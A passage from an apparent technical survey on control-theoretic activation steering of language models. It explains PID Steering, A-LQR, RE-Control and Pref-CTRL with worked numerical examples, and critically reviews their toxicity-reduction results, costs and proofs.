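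When $K_i = K_d = 0$, the correction is $u(k) = K_p\, r(k)$, a difference of means multiplied by a strength. Activation Addition (ActAdd), a basic steering method, adds this vector, so Nguyen and colleagues class it as proportional control. They also class directional ablation and Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT) as proportional control. Mean-AcT computes its vectors layer by layer, as in the steps above.

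The comparison fits Mean-AcT best. ActAdd takes its differences from the unsteered model, so a correction at layer 3 does not affect the error recorded at layer 10, and there is no feedback even while the designer is computing the vectors. Nguyen and colleagues also allow PID Steering to use such differences, but the integral term would then add up errors that the steering never reduces, and the correction would tend to grow with depth.

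### The leftover error

Let $e(k)$ be the average difference between desired and undesired activations at layer $k$, before the correction. If a layer multiplied every activation by the same matrix $A$, then adding $u(k)$ to the undesired activations would leave a difference of $A\,(e(k) - u(k))$ at the next layer. Real layers are nonlinear and treat different texts differently. Nguyen and colleagues take $A(k)$ to be the layer's average response to small changes and collect everything else in a disturbance $w(k)$:

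$$e(k+1) = A(k)\,\bigl(e(k) - u(k)\bigr) + w(k).$$

The disturbance $w$ has two parts. One arises when the layer acts unusually on texts that also have unusually large errors, and it vanishes if all the texts behave alike. The other comes from the layer's curvature and grows with the square of the gap between the steered and desired activations. So $w$ depends partly on the steering, unlike an external disturbance such as the weather outside a heated room.

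The effect of proportional control is easiest to see with single numbers. Take $a = 0.9$ for the layer, $K_p = 0.5$ and a constant $w = 0.2$. Since $u(k) = 0.5\,e(k)$,

$$e(k+1) = 0.9 \times 0.5\, e(k) + 0.2 = 0.45\, e(k) + 0.2.$$

The error stops changing when $e = 0.45\,e + 0.2$, that is, at $e = 0.2/0.55 \approx 0.36$. In general it settles at

$$e = \frac{w}{1 - a(1 - K_p)}.$$

Raising the gain helps only up to a point. At $K_p = 1$, each correction removes the whole error, but the next layer adds 0.2 again. Above 1, each correction overshoots and the error oscillates. It settles only if $a(1-K_p)$ lies between −1 and 1. The denominator is then less than 2, so proportional control cannot bring the final error below half of $w$, here 0.1.

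An integral term removes the leftover error. Let $s(k)$ be the sum of the earlier errors and set $K_i = 0.1$, so that

$$e(k+1) = 0.45\, e(k) - 0.09\, s(k) + 0.2, \qquad s(k+1) = s(k) + e(k).$$

The sum stays constant only when the error is zero, and the first equation then gives $s \approx 2.22$. At that point, a correction of 0.22 pushes the undesired activations just far enough past the target for the next layer's disturbance to bring them back to it.

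The table shows the error at different layers, starting from 1, for proportional control and for two strengths of integral control.

| Layer | Proportional only | With $K_i = 0.1$ | With $K_i = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.36 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Real activations are vectors, so an integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that some input to the layer could produce. Changing the gains does not remove the rest. Zero error means only that the two averages are equal. Individual toxic texts can still be far from the target if their deviations cancel out in the average.

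### Stability and overshoot

A badly chosen integral gain can make the error grow instead of shrink. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition meant to rule this out. Let $M$ be the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a vector, and $q$ the largest factor by which it can magnify the error once the proportional correction is in place. The loop should be stable if

$$q + M K_i < 1.$$

In the example, $q = 0.45$ and $M = 0.9$, so integral gains up to about 0.61 are safe.

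The published proof contains a sign error, and the argument fails once the sign is corrected. The condition does hold for a single positive number $a$, as in the example, but it isn't sufficient if a layer can reverse the error. With $a = -0.5$, $K_p = 1$ and $K_i = 0.1$, the left-hand side is only 0.05, yet the error grows by about 5% per layer because each correction pushes it the wrong way. This may not matter much in practice. Nguyen and colleagues report that layers preserve the sign of the error along its initial direction, as one would expect from a residual stream that carries most of its content forward. But the guarantee requires this as an extra assumption, for other directions as well.

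The condition is also strict for real models. For Gemma-2-2B with $K_p = 1$, Nguyen and colleagues put the limit on $K_i$ at 0.1355. Since $q$ is zero at that proportional gain, the limit implies an $M$ of about 7.4, and $K_p$ would have to lie between 0.86 and 1.14. In their experiments on this model, some settings with $K_p = 0$, far outside that range, still reduced toxicity, so the condition is a poor guide to which gains work.

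Even a stable integral term can overshoot, as the last column of the table shows. The sum of past errors shrinks only while the error is negative. Once the sum has grown too large, the activations must stay past the target for several layers before the correction comes down. Nguyen and colleagues show that a larger integral gain raises their upper bound on the first overshoot, and that the gain with the fastest guaranteed convergence also allows a large overshoot.

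A derivative term should help by reducing the push while the error is falling. Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that it never increases the first overshoot if $K_d$ is small enough for the error to fall steadily beforehand. Their proof assumes that the controllers with and without the derivative term reach the last step before the peak in the same state, which they generally would not. In the example with $K_i = 0.3$, setting $K_d = 0.2$ reduces the overshoot from 0.43 to 0.39.

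### Steady states in a finite network

The leftover error is the error that remains if the loop runs long enough. A thermostat can run for weeks, but a loop that runs across the layers of Llama-3-8B has only 32 of them before the model produces a token. In one demonstration, Nguyen and colleagues used a Llama-style network with 150 layers and random weights. Proportional control levelled off at a nonzero error, adding the integral term brought the error to about zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot smaller. This confirms the theory in a network deep enough for it to apply, but the network had learned nothing, so there was no behaviour to steer.

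The same demonstration on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a trained model of ordinary depth, is better evidence, but the plot shows only the part of the error that still pointed in its initial direction. This part can reach zero while a sizeable error remains in other directions.

Differences between layers may be a bigger problem than depth. In the example, 20 layers were plenty, but only because $a$ and $w$ never changed. In a trained model, every layer has its own weights, and an integral term tuned to one disturbance can be wrong for the next. Suppose the controller with $K_i = 0.1$ has settled and $w$ then switches from 0.2 to −0.2. The accumulated correction now adds to the disturbance instead of cancelling it. The error reaches about −0.6 after three layers and stays larger in magnitude than under proportional control for six layers, which is a substantial part of the computation in a 32-layer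 model.

Nguyen and colleagues' theory does allow for this, since their bound on the error includes a term for how fast the required correction changes between layers. They also acknowledge that one cannot know at which layer the error will settle, so they recommend reducing it quickly and using the derivative term to limit overshoot. For a language model, "steady state" probably best describes the error over the last several layers, which a designer can measure directly on texts not used to compute the corrections.

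### Toxicity results

In their main language-model test relevant to ordinary use, Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B to write less toxic text. They did not steer any model toward truthfulness. They gave the models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to offensive continuations. A trained classifier and two language models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and QVQ-72B-Preview, judged the results. The test used PID-AcT, a version of PID Steering that adds the integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT.

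The tests for side effects were accuracy on MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia sentences. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 14 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

| Model and method | Toxic: classifier | Toxic: Llama judge | Toxic: QVQ judge | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 14.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
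| Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 3.23% | 3.70% | 14.92 | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-2B, PID-AcT | 0.51% | 2.90% | 3.40% | 15.22 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 15.81% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 5.09% | 5.73% | 9.83 | 64.2% |
| Llama3-8B, PID-AcT | 0.72% | 4.36% | 4.90% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

PID-AcT had the lowest toxicity on every measure. It reduced toxic text about eightfold on both models according to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues say the language-model judges also found reductions of that size, but the factor was between 3.2 and 4.6 in the judges' figures. The side effects were small, with MMLU falling by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

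Mean-AcT, which uses only proportional control, already provided most of the benefit. On Gemma, it lowered the classifier's count from 4.17% to 0.68%. Adding the integral and derivative terms lowered it to 0.51%, but that difference is smaller than the ±0.21 reported for each figure. The QVQ judge's scores varied less between runs and more clearly support a small gain from the added terms, of 0.3 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

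That gain may not come from anything specific to PID control. An integral term adds to the push whenever the errors at successive layers point in similar directions, and a stronger push alone should reduce toxicity further. In the researchers' sweep on Gemma, toxicity dropped sharply as $K_i$ rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off, which fits either explanation. When they steered an image generator toward visual styles, PID-AcT at middle strengths expressed the style more strongly than Mean-AcT but preserved the picture's content slightly less well, which is roughly what one would expect from a stronger push.

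### Corrections computed in advance

Skifstad and colleagues raise the main objection to PID Steering, that it is effectively open loop, although Nguyen and colleagues call it closed-loop. Both descriptions have some basis. While the designer computes the vectors, each correction depends on the error that remains after the earlier ones, averaged over the example texts. But when a user asks a question, the model adds the same stored vectors whatever its activations are.

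The example shows what this costs. Suppose the integral controller has settled on the average text, where $w = 0.2$, and the stored correction is 0.22 per layer. A new prompt happens to have a disturbance of 0.3. A controller that measured the error on this prompt would raise its correction until the error was back at zero. With the stored correction, the error follows

$$e(k+1) = 0.9\,(e(k) - 0.22) + 0.3 \approx 0.9\, e(k) + 0.1.$$

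The error starts at zero and reaches about 0.95 after 28 layers. Even a proportional controller with no integral term would do better if it measured the error live, since its error would settle at 0.55. Integral control is attractive because it removes errors of unknown cause, but it loses this property when the corrections are fixed in advance.

Skifstad and colleagues therefore built an online version, Setpoint-PID, as a baseline for their own controller. At each layer it reads the current activation along the difference-of-means direction $v_k$ and compares the reading with the setpoint, which is $\lambda$ times the distance between the two averages. The difference is the error $\alpha_k$, a single number, and a PID rule turns it into a push along $v_k$:

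$$u_k = \Bigl(K_p\,\alpha_k + K_i \sum_{j<k} \alpha_j + K_d\,(\alpha_k - \alpha_{k-1})\Bigr)\, v_k.$$

Unlike the stored corrections of PID Steering, this push varies with the activation. However, a few layers with large readings can dominate the sum in the integral term, because activations and setpoints are larger at some layers than at others.

Skifstad and colleagues repeated the toxicity test with several methods, tuning each one themselves. The table gives the percentage of continuations the classifier labelled toxic and, in brackets, the perplexity of the generated text as measured by another model, Mistral 7B.

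| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | Setpoint-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% (8.9) | 0.18% (31.9) | 1.50% (12.7) | 0.04% (192) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% (9.0) | 0.50% (8.7) | 0.86% (8.2) | 0.80% (11.7) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% (9.0) | 0.04% (23.0) | 0.34% (12.7) | 0.66% (376) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% (6.7) | 0.72% (7.9) | 0.70% (7.6) | 0.66% (8.1) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% (8.3) | 0.78% (8.0) | 0.96% (7.9) | 0.20% (8.8) |
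| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% (8.3) | 3.64% (10.0) | 3.52% (9.0) | 0.60% (8.2) |

PID-AcT did worse here than in the original paper. Toxicity was lower with Mean-AcT than with PID-AcT on four of the six models, although on two of those Mean-AcT also damaged the text much more. Neither method reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. This doesn't refute the original results, because researchers presenting a rival method may put less effort into tuning a baseline, but it does suggest that the advantage of the integral and derivative terms is fragile.

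Live measurement clearly helped on the two largest models in the table. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Setpoint-PID and PID-AcT were about equally effective, but Setpoint-PID produced less natural text. The two methods also differ in more than feedback, since Setpoint-PID aims at a tunable setpoint and pushes along only one direction per layer. On Qwen-2.5-14B, Linear-AcT, a fixed method that can rescale activations as well as shift them, reduced toxicity to 0.78%, so much of the improvement on that model did not require feedback.

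The perplexities of 192 and 376 mean that Setpoint-PID badly degraded the output of two small models. Skifstad and colleagues tuned all the methods for low toxicity and a varied vocabulary, and used perplexity only as a check. A jumble of unrelated words can score well on both tuning criteria, which is probably why the tuning selected these settings.

A second experiment, using only highly toxic prompts, shows that a modest increase in steering strength can ruin the output. On Llama-3-8B, 39.7% of the unsteered continuations were toxic. Setpoint-PID reduced this to 15.0% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 2.7% at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 1.5$ only 0.7% were toxic, but the share of distinct words fell from 26% to 7%, and the classifier was mostly scoring repetitive text. Qwen-2.5-14B tolerated stronger steering. At $\lambda = 1.5$ it produced no toxic continuations, and 23% of its words were distinct,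 compared with 30% without steering.

Measuring at every layer also slows the model down. On the same graphics card, Llama-3-8B generated 47.3 tokens per second unsteered, 47.6 with ActAdd and 34.5 with Setpoint-PID.

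## Planning corrections across layers

A PID rule computes each correction from present and past errors. It does not account for what the remaining layers will do, although the model's weights determine this and anyone who can steer a model can also inspect its weights. A controller that used this information could leave an error alone if later layers would shrink it, and correct it early if they would magnify it.

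Later layers can change an edit a great deal. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) explains that the added vector reaches the end of the network together with every later layer's response to it. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering turned the activation by about 12 degrees at the edited layer and by more than 40 degrees at the last one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector for each layer to improve reasoning and found that the shift caused by an early vector soon became almost orthogonal to the vectors trained for later layers. A push toward truth at layer 10 may therefore have a quite different direction by layer 20.

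### The linear quadratic regulator

The standard way to plan such corrections is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which Rudolf Kalman developed around 1960. It assumes that each layer acts on the deviation $x_k$ from a target by multiplying it by a known matrix, so that

$$x_{k+1} = A_k x_k + u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the correction. It then looks for the corrections that minimise a total cost:

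$$J = x_T^\top Q_T\, x_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} \left( x_k^\top Q_k\, x_k + u_k^\top R_k\, u_k \right).$$

The matrices $Q_k$ set the penalty on deviations, and $R_k$ set the penalty on corrections. Both penalties are quadratic, so doubling a correction quadruples its penalty. This favours several small corrections over one large one, which suits language models because large corrections tend to ruin the text.

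One step with single numbers shows how the gain arises. Suppose the current error is $e$, the last layer multiplies it by 0.9, and a correction $u$ then reduces it. (In the PID model above, the correction came before the layer.) If the final error has weight 1 and effort has weight $r$, the cost is

$$(0.9e - u)^2 + r u^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$u = \frac{0.9}{1 + r}\, e.$$

The gain is 0.45 when $r = 1$ and 0.18 when $r = 4$. Even with the smaller penalty on effort, $r = 1$, the best correction removes only half of the error that would otherwise remain, because removing the rest would increase the effort penalty by more than it reduced the error penalty.

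We calculate the earlier gains by working backward. With $r = 1$ and the best correction at the last layer, an error of $e$ just before that layer leads to a total penalty of $0.405\,e^2$. To repeat the calculation one layer earlier, we replace the final weight with 0.405, which gives a gain of $0.9 \times 0.405 / (0.405 + 1) \approx 0.26$. The table compares this plan with three others. Each starts from an error of 1 with two layers to go, with no penalty on the error in between.

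| Plan | First correction | Second correction | Final error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Wait for the last layer | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Remove the whole error at once | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The first gain depends on how much the second layer shrinks or amplifies errors. If the second layer multiplied errors by 0.3 instead of 0.9, the first gain would fall to 0.04, since the second layer would remove most of the error anyway. If the second layer doubled errors, the first gain would rise to 0.60. A proportional controller with one fixed gain would make the same first correction in both cases.

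For vectors, the same backward pass starts from $S_T = Q_T$ and computes

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1} (A_k - K_k),$$

known as the Riccati recursion. $S_k$ prices a deviation at layer $k$, given the best corrections from there on, and the correction is $u_k = -K_k x_k$. The gains depend only on the layers and the chosen prices, so a designer can compute them before anyone asks the model a question.

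### A-LQR

Activation-LQR (A-LQR), which Skifstad and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this method to a language model. The preparation takes three steps:

1. Average the activations on desired examples at every layer. For truthfulness, these are questions joined to true answers.
2. At each average, compute the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in every output for a small change in each input. This is $A_k$.
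3. Run the recursion backward from the last layer and store the gains $K_k$.

While the model answers, the controller reads the activation $z_k$ of the last token at every layer and adds

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\, K_k v_k,$$

where $\beta_k^*$ is the setpoint scaled to the layer and $v_k$ the difference-of-means direction. The bracket is a single number, the live error. The vector $K_k v_k$ never changes, so the planning fixes the direction of the push and its size per unit of error, and feedback decides only how much of it to apply. If effort cost nothing, $K_k$ would equal $A_k$, and the push would simply cancel the error in the form that the layer passes on.

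Ordinary LQR would correct the activation's whole deviation from the planned path. A-LQR corrects only the part along $v_k$, because pulling every activation toward one average would also erase information about the question's content. But the gains are optimal for the full problem and are not guaranteed to be optimal for this reduced one.

A-LQR also keeps no record of past errors. It behaves like proportional control, so a constant disturbance leaves a constant error.

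On ordinary prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Skifstad and colleagues found that A-LQR reduced toxic text by a factor of 17 to 110 on seven models with up to 32 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-70B, toxic text fell by a factor of 5, from 5.64% to 1.12%. The text mostly stayed fluent, although perplexity on Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 9.0 to 22.4.

Much of this could come from live measurement instead of planning, since Setpoint-PID, the online PID controller, uses the same setpoint. On highly toxic prompts, Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity more than A-LQR at every shared value of $\lambda$, the number that scales the setpoint. Comparing them at equal $\lambda$ is misleading, however, because the penalty on effort makes A-LQR stop short of its setpoint. The table instead pairs the settings with the most similar toxicity, leaving out those the researchers marked as degraded. It gives the percentage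 of toxic continuations and, in brackets, the percentage of distinct word pairs, which falls when text becomes repetitive.

| Model | Unsteered | Setpoint-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.7% (66%) | 7.0% (60%) | 6.9% (54%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.2% (62%) | 0.4% (58%) | 1.0% (56%) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.0% (63%) | 4.7% (58%) | 4.2% (63%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.7% (69%) | 2.7% (54%) | 3.7% (58%) |
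| Gemma-2-9B | 30.7% (65%) | 3.7% (87%) | 3.8% (64%) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31.3% (76%) | 0.0% (67%) | 0.0% (76%) |

A-LQR kept word variety closer to the unsteered level on the four larger models, and Setpoint-PID did so on the two smallest. This is modest evidence that planning helps. Counting word pairs is a crude test of quality, and a figure far above the unsteered one, like the 87% for Gemma-2-9B, may reflect incoherent text.

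The weights $Q$ and $R$ also need tuning. Increasing the weight on error reduced toxicity at every setpoint but soon made the text incoherent. Skifstad and colleagues chose the weights for toxicity and reused them for truthfulness. A-LQR still beat the other methods on truthfulness for most models, and it might score higher with better weights.

### Are the layers linear enough?

Real layers are nonlinear, so a Jacobian approximates a layer accurately only near the activation where it was computed. Computing new Jacobians for every token would be far too slow. A-LQR therefore relies on each layer having roughly the same Jacobian for every prompt.

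To test this, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B from different prompts and compared them in pairs. The few output directions that the layer amplifies most dominate each Jacobian. The comparison scores how well these directions match between two Jacobians, weighted by their strength, from 0 (no overlap) to 1. For unrelated prompts, scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but were lower in the middle. For prompts that were all about clouds, scores were around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models showed similar patterns.

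The approximation is weakest in the middle layers, which is inconvenient because the truth directions that Poulis and colleagues tested did not begin to handle negated statements correctly until those layers.

The score also ignores which inputs produce the outputs. Consider the matrices

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

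Both amplify the first output direction by 2 and the second by 1, so their similarity is 1. But a small change of $(1, 0)$ in the input becomes $(2, 0)$ under $W$ and $(0, 1)$ under $X$. Two Jacobians of the same layer are unlikely to differ this much, since the residual stream carries much of the input through unchanged. Still, a correction planned with the wrong Jacobian could go wrong in a way that the score would not show.

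Skifstad and colleagues tested more directly whether the controller can keep a real model near a planned path. They recorded the activations for one prompt, then used LQR to steer the model toward them as it ran on another. Tracking remained stable even with jailbreak attempts, and when the planned path came from a prompt about code and the input was in Japanese. This experiment used ordinary LQR on the whole deviation, so it supports the linear approximation more than A-LQR's reduced version of the control law.

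### The tracking-error bound

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a controlled activation can stray. Let $\bar z_k$ be the average desired activation at layer $k$ and $x_k = z_k - \bar z_k$ the deviation from it. Then

$$\lVert x_k \rVert \leq \lVert \Phi_{k,1} \rVert\, \lVert x_1 \rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \lVert \Phi_{k,i+1} \rVert \left( \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert + \frac{L_i}{2} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \right),$$

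where $\Phi_{k,j}$ is the product of the matrices $A_i - K_i$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$. These matrices describe how a deviation changes from one layer to the next once the correction is in place.

The first term is what remains of the initial deviation. The sum adds up two kinds of error introduced by the layers. One, $\varepsilon_i$, arises because feeding the average activation at layer $i$ through that layer does not give exactly the average activation at layer $i+1$. The other comes from the layer's curvature, which $L_i$ bounds, and grows with the square of the deviation.

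In a scalar example, suppose each layer multiplies the deviation by 0.9 and the two kinds of error together add at most 0.1 per layer. With a gain of 0.45, each layer keeps $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$ of the previous deviation, and the bound settles at $0.1 / 0.55 \approx 0.18$. With a gain of 0.18, it settles at $0.1 / 0.28 \approx 0.36$. Quadrupling the penalty on effort, which lowers the gain from 0.45 to 0.18, therefore roughly doubles the guaranteed limit.

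The proof assumes that the layers are smooth, that their curvature stays limited near the average path, and that the controller applies $u_k = -K_k x_k$ to the whole deviation. A-LQR does not meet the last condition because it responds only to the error along $v_k$, so the theorem applies to a similar controller rather than to A-LQR itself.

A corollary bounds the error in the reading, $v_k^\top z_k - \beta_k^*$, instead of the distance between activations. Its proof also assumes that the average path lies exactly on the setpoint, $v_k^\top \bar z_k = \beta_k^*$, which the setpoint formula does not ensure. In the earlier example with average readings of 9 and 4, the average path is off target by 4 at $\lambda = 1$, so the bound has to grow by 4. A single value of $\lambda$ is unlikely to close the gap at every layer.

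In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured deviation stayed below the bound at all layers. The curvature limits came from the largest values in a sample of similar runs, so the result is a consistency check and not a guarantee for new prompts. The bound became looser for unusual prompts, though the deviation remained stable.

Even a tight bound would limit only the distance from a target activation or reading, which does not directly show whether the answer is true. A-LQR can reliably strengthen a feature without making the text accurate. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B toward football and church at once, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2.5 raised the share of texts about football from 14% to 90% and the share about church from 2% to 62%. One of these texts covers both topics, as intended, but it dates the football club Nottingham Forest to 1892 instead of 1865 and falsely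 presents its neighbour Notts County as a renamed church. A setpoint for truth is closer to what we want, but how well the reading matches the facts still depends on the labels behind $v_k$.

### RE-Control

A-LQR plans only as far as the next token and then starts again. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents RE-Control, a method that plans over the rest of the answer. It trains a small network, called a value function, to predict from the current state how good the finished answer will be, and it does not model the layers.

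Suppose the reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If half of the likely continuations of an unfinished answer end up true, its value is 0.5. If the next token leaves only a fifth of them true, the value drops to 0.2. In general, the value $V$ of the state $s_t$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s_t) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\,[V(s_{t+1})] & \text{before the end} \\ r & \text{at the end,} \end{cases}$$

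where $r$ is the reward for the complete answer. Training pulls each prediction toward the prediction one token later, and the last prediction toward the reward, so that information about the outcome spreads back to earlier tokens.

At run time, RE-Control starts with a correction of $u_t = 0$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction in which the value rises fastest:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha\, \nabla V(s_t + u_t).$$

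For example, let $V(s) = 5 - (s-2)^2$, which peaks at 2, and start at $s = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.1$. The slope is 4, so the first update gives $u = 0.4$. The slope at $s = 0.4$ is 3.2, so the second update gives $u = 0.72$. RE-Control keeps the correction small by stopping early. With too many updates, the variety of the text and its relevance to the prompt fell almost to zero.

Kong and colleagues trained the value function on HH-RLHF, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of about 161,000 samples, using one sampled response per prompt. A separate reward model scored the responses. GPT-4 then compared the steered model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones on 300 test prompts. The table gives the share of steered responses that GPT-4 rated better and, in brackets, the running time in hours.

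| Method | Vicuna-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.6% (0.60) | 42.3% (0.67) |
| Fixed vector | 64.3% (0.65) | 52.6% (0.56) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 66.0% (0.69) | 52.3% (0.59) |
| RE-Control | 75.6% (0.85) | 58.0% (1.93) |
| RE-Control and instruction | 80.3% (0.93) | 62.6% (2.00) |

RE-Control clearly beat the fixed vector, but that vector was a weak baseline. It used the weights of a linear regression that predicted the reward, and Li and colleagues found that weights trained for prediction steer less well than a difference of means. On Falcon, RE-Control raised the average reward from 3.44 to only 3.51, while an instruction raised it to 4.01.

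In these experiments, RE-Control edited only the output of the last layer. Such an edit can only change the scores of the possible next tokens, so it amounts to a context-dependent logit bias. Kong and colleagues suggest that RE-Control combines well with prompting because editing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities, but that cannot explain these results, since the edits only changed token probabilities. The method could also edit the stored attention data from earlier tokens, but they left this for future work.

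This experiment did not test truthfulness. To steer toward truthful answers, a designer could use a grader's verdict on the finished answer as the reward, as in the example above. RE-Control would then have the self-reading problem in a pure form, because the value function is both the sensor and the source of the correction. The value function also learned from unedited states, and an edited state may not have the same expected reward as the unedited states it resembles.

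### Pref-CTRL

RE-Control learns from one score per response, but its datasets consist of pairs in which a person preferred one response to another. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, use these pairs as well. They add two terms to the training loss:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(V(s^{+}) - V(s^{-})\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \bigl(V(s) - V(s^{+})\bigr)^2,$$

where $s^+$, $s^-$ and $s$ are the final states of the preferred response, the rejected response and the model's own response, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term rewards the network for ranking the pair correctly. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher, 0.69 if the two tie, and 1.31 if the order is reversed. The second keeps the value of the model's own response close to that of the preferred one, so that the network does not learn extreme scores.

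Ashrafi and colleagues tested this on two models and two datasets, with three language models as judges. The largest improvement over RE-Control was on Vicuna-7B with SHP, a dataset of answers from Reddit. The win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.5% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% with GPT-5.1. On HH-RLHF with the other model, Hermes3-8B, the gains were between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Ashrafi and colleagues mark these gains as statistically significant, but with 1,000 test prompts, a gain of 0.2 points is two more wins. On datasets the value function had not seen, the gains were about two points.

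The ranking term alone sometimes hurt performance. On HH-RLHF, it lowered Vicuna's win rate from 85.4% to 82.5% with one judge, and adding the second term raised it to 85.6%. A simpler method, which adds a steering vector only when the prompt meets a condition, scored higher than Pref-CTRL with two of the three judges. Fine-tuning on the same kind of preferences beat Pref-CTRL in all four settings with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

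These gains are too small to affect a designer's choice much, but the ranking term seems promising for truthfulness. A true and a false answer to the same question would form a natural pair. The network could not rank the two correctly just by recognising familiar questions, though it could still rely on differences in style.

### Data and cost

The main practical difference is in what each method needs before the model can answer its first question.

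| | A-LQR | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | desired and undesired example texts | prompts, sampled responses and their rewards | the same, plus preferred and rejected responses |
| Preparation | Jacobians and gains | training a small network | training a small network |
| Place of the edit | every layer | last layer | last layer |
| Work per token | one correction per layer | 30 to 200 gradient steps | 100 gradient steps |
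| Planning horizon | the remaining layers | the rest of the answer | the rest of the answer |

Collecting responses and rewards is the most demanding part of RE-Control. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models…*, put the number of SHP prompts at 349,000. For truthfulness, someone would also have to check whether each response was true, which is harder than scoring its tone. A-LQR needs far less labelled data, but its labels have to isolate the right direction.

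Their own method avoids training by trying random corrections. It generates several complete answers, each with different noise added near the output, scores them with a reward model, and moves the average correction toward the corrections whose answers scored well. After a few rounds it keeps the best answer. This achieved higher rewards than RE-Control, but it shifts computation from training to run time. It also requires a reward model that can score answers to new questions, and one that could reliably score their truthfulness would already solve much of the problem.

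A-LQR's overhead is mainly memory. The Jacobians for Qwen2.5-14B took 4 GB on top of the model's 13.6 GB with a memory-saving method, and 13 GB on top of 26 GB with the direct one. For Llama-3.1-70B, even the memory-saving method took 28 GB. During use, Skifstad and colleagues store the full gain matrices, which occupy 2 GB for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.2 GB for Qwen2.5-32B. This seems unnecessary, because the control law only uses the product $K_k v_k$. Storing that one vector per layer would take about half a megabyte for the smaller Llama model and replace a matrix multiplication with a vector addition.

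In larger systems, the Jacobians become impossible to store. One video generator has about 88 million activation values at each step, and a single full Jacobian would occupy more than 30 petabytes. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps only the few directions in which desired and undesired examples differ most, and plans within those. The same reduction could lower the memory and computation A-LQR needs for language models, but the plan would miss any effect of an edit that leaves these directions and returns to them at a later layer.

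A-LQR and RE-Control are closer in how much they slow generation than their designs suggest. A-LQR lowered Llama-3-8B's speed from 47.3 to 33.9 tokens per second, so each answer took about 40% longer. RE-Control took 42% longer than the unchanged model on Vicuna-7B, which is about the same size as Llama-3-8B. On Falcon-7B, where it used 200 updates per token instead of 30, it took nearly three times as long as the unchanged model. The hardware and batch sizes differed, so these figures are only a rough guide. Skifstad and colleagues did not include RE-Control among their baselines. A comparison on truthfulness would need to give both methods the same labelled answers.

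## Keeping activations inside a permitted region

A controller with a permitted region acts only when an activation leaves the region, and then makes the smallest correction that brings it back. This differs from a controller with a setpoint, which corrects every activation that misses the target, including those that were fine to begin with. A permitted region suits truthfulness because nobody has shown that true answers share a single measured value that could serve as a setpoint, and because many of a good model's answers need no correction.

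Mathematically, the error becomes a constraint. A-LQR balances error against effort, so some of each remains. With a constraint, the edit must bring the activation into the region, however large that edit has to be.

### LiSeCo's closed-form edit

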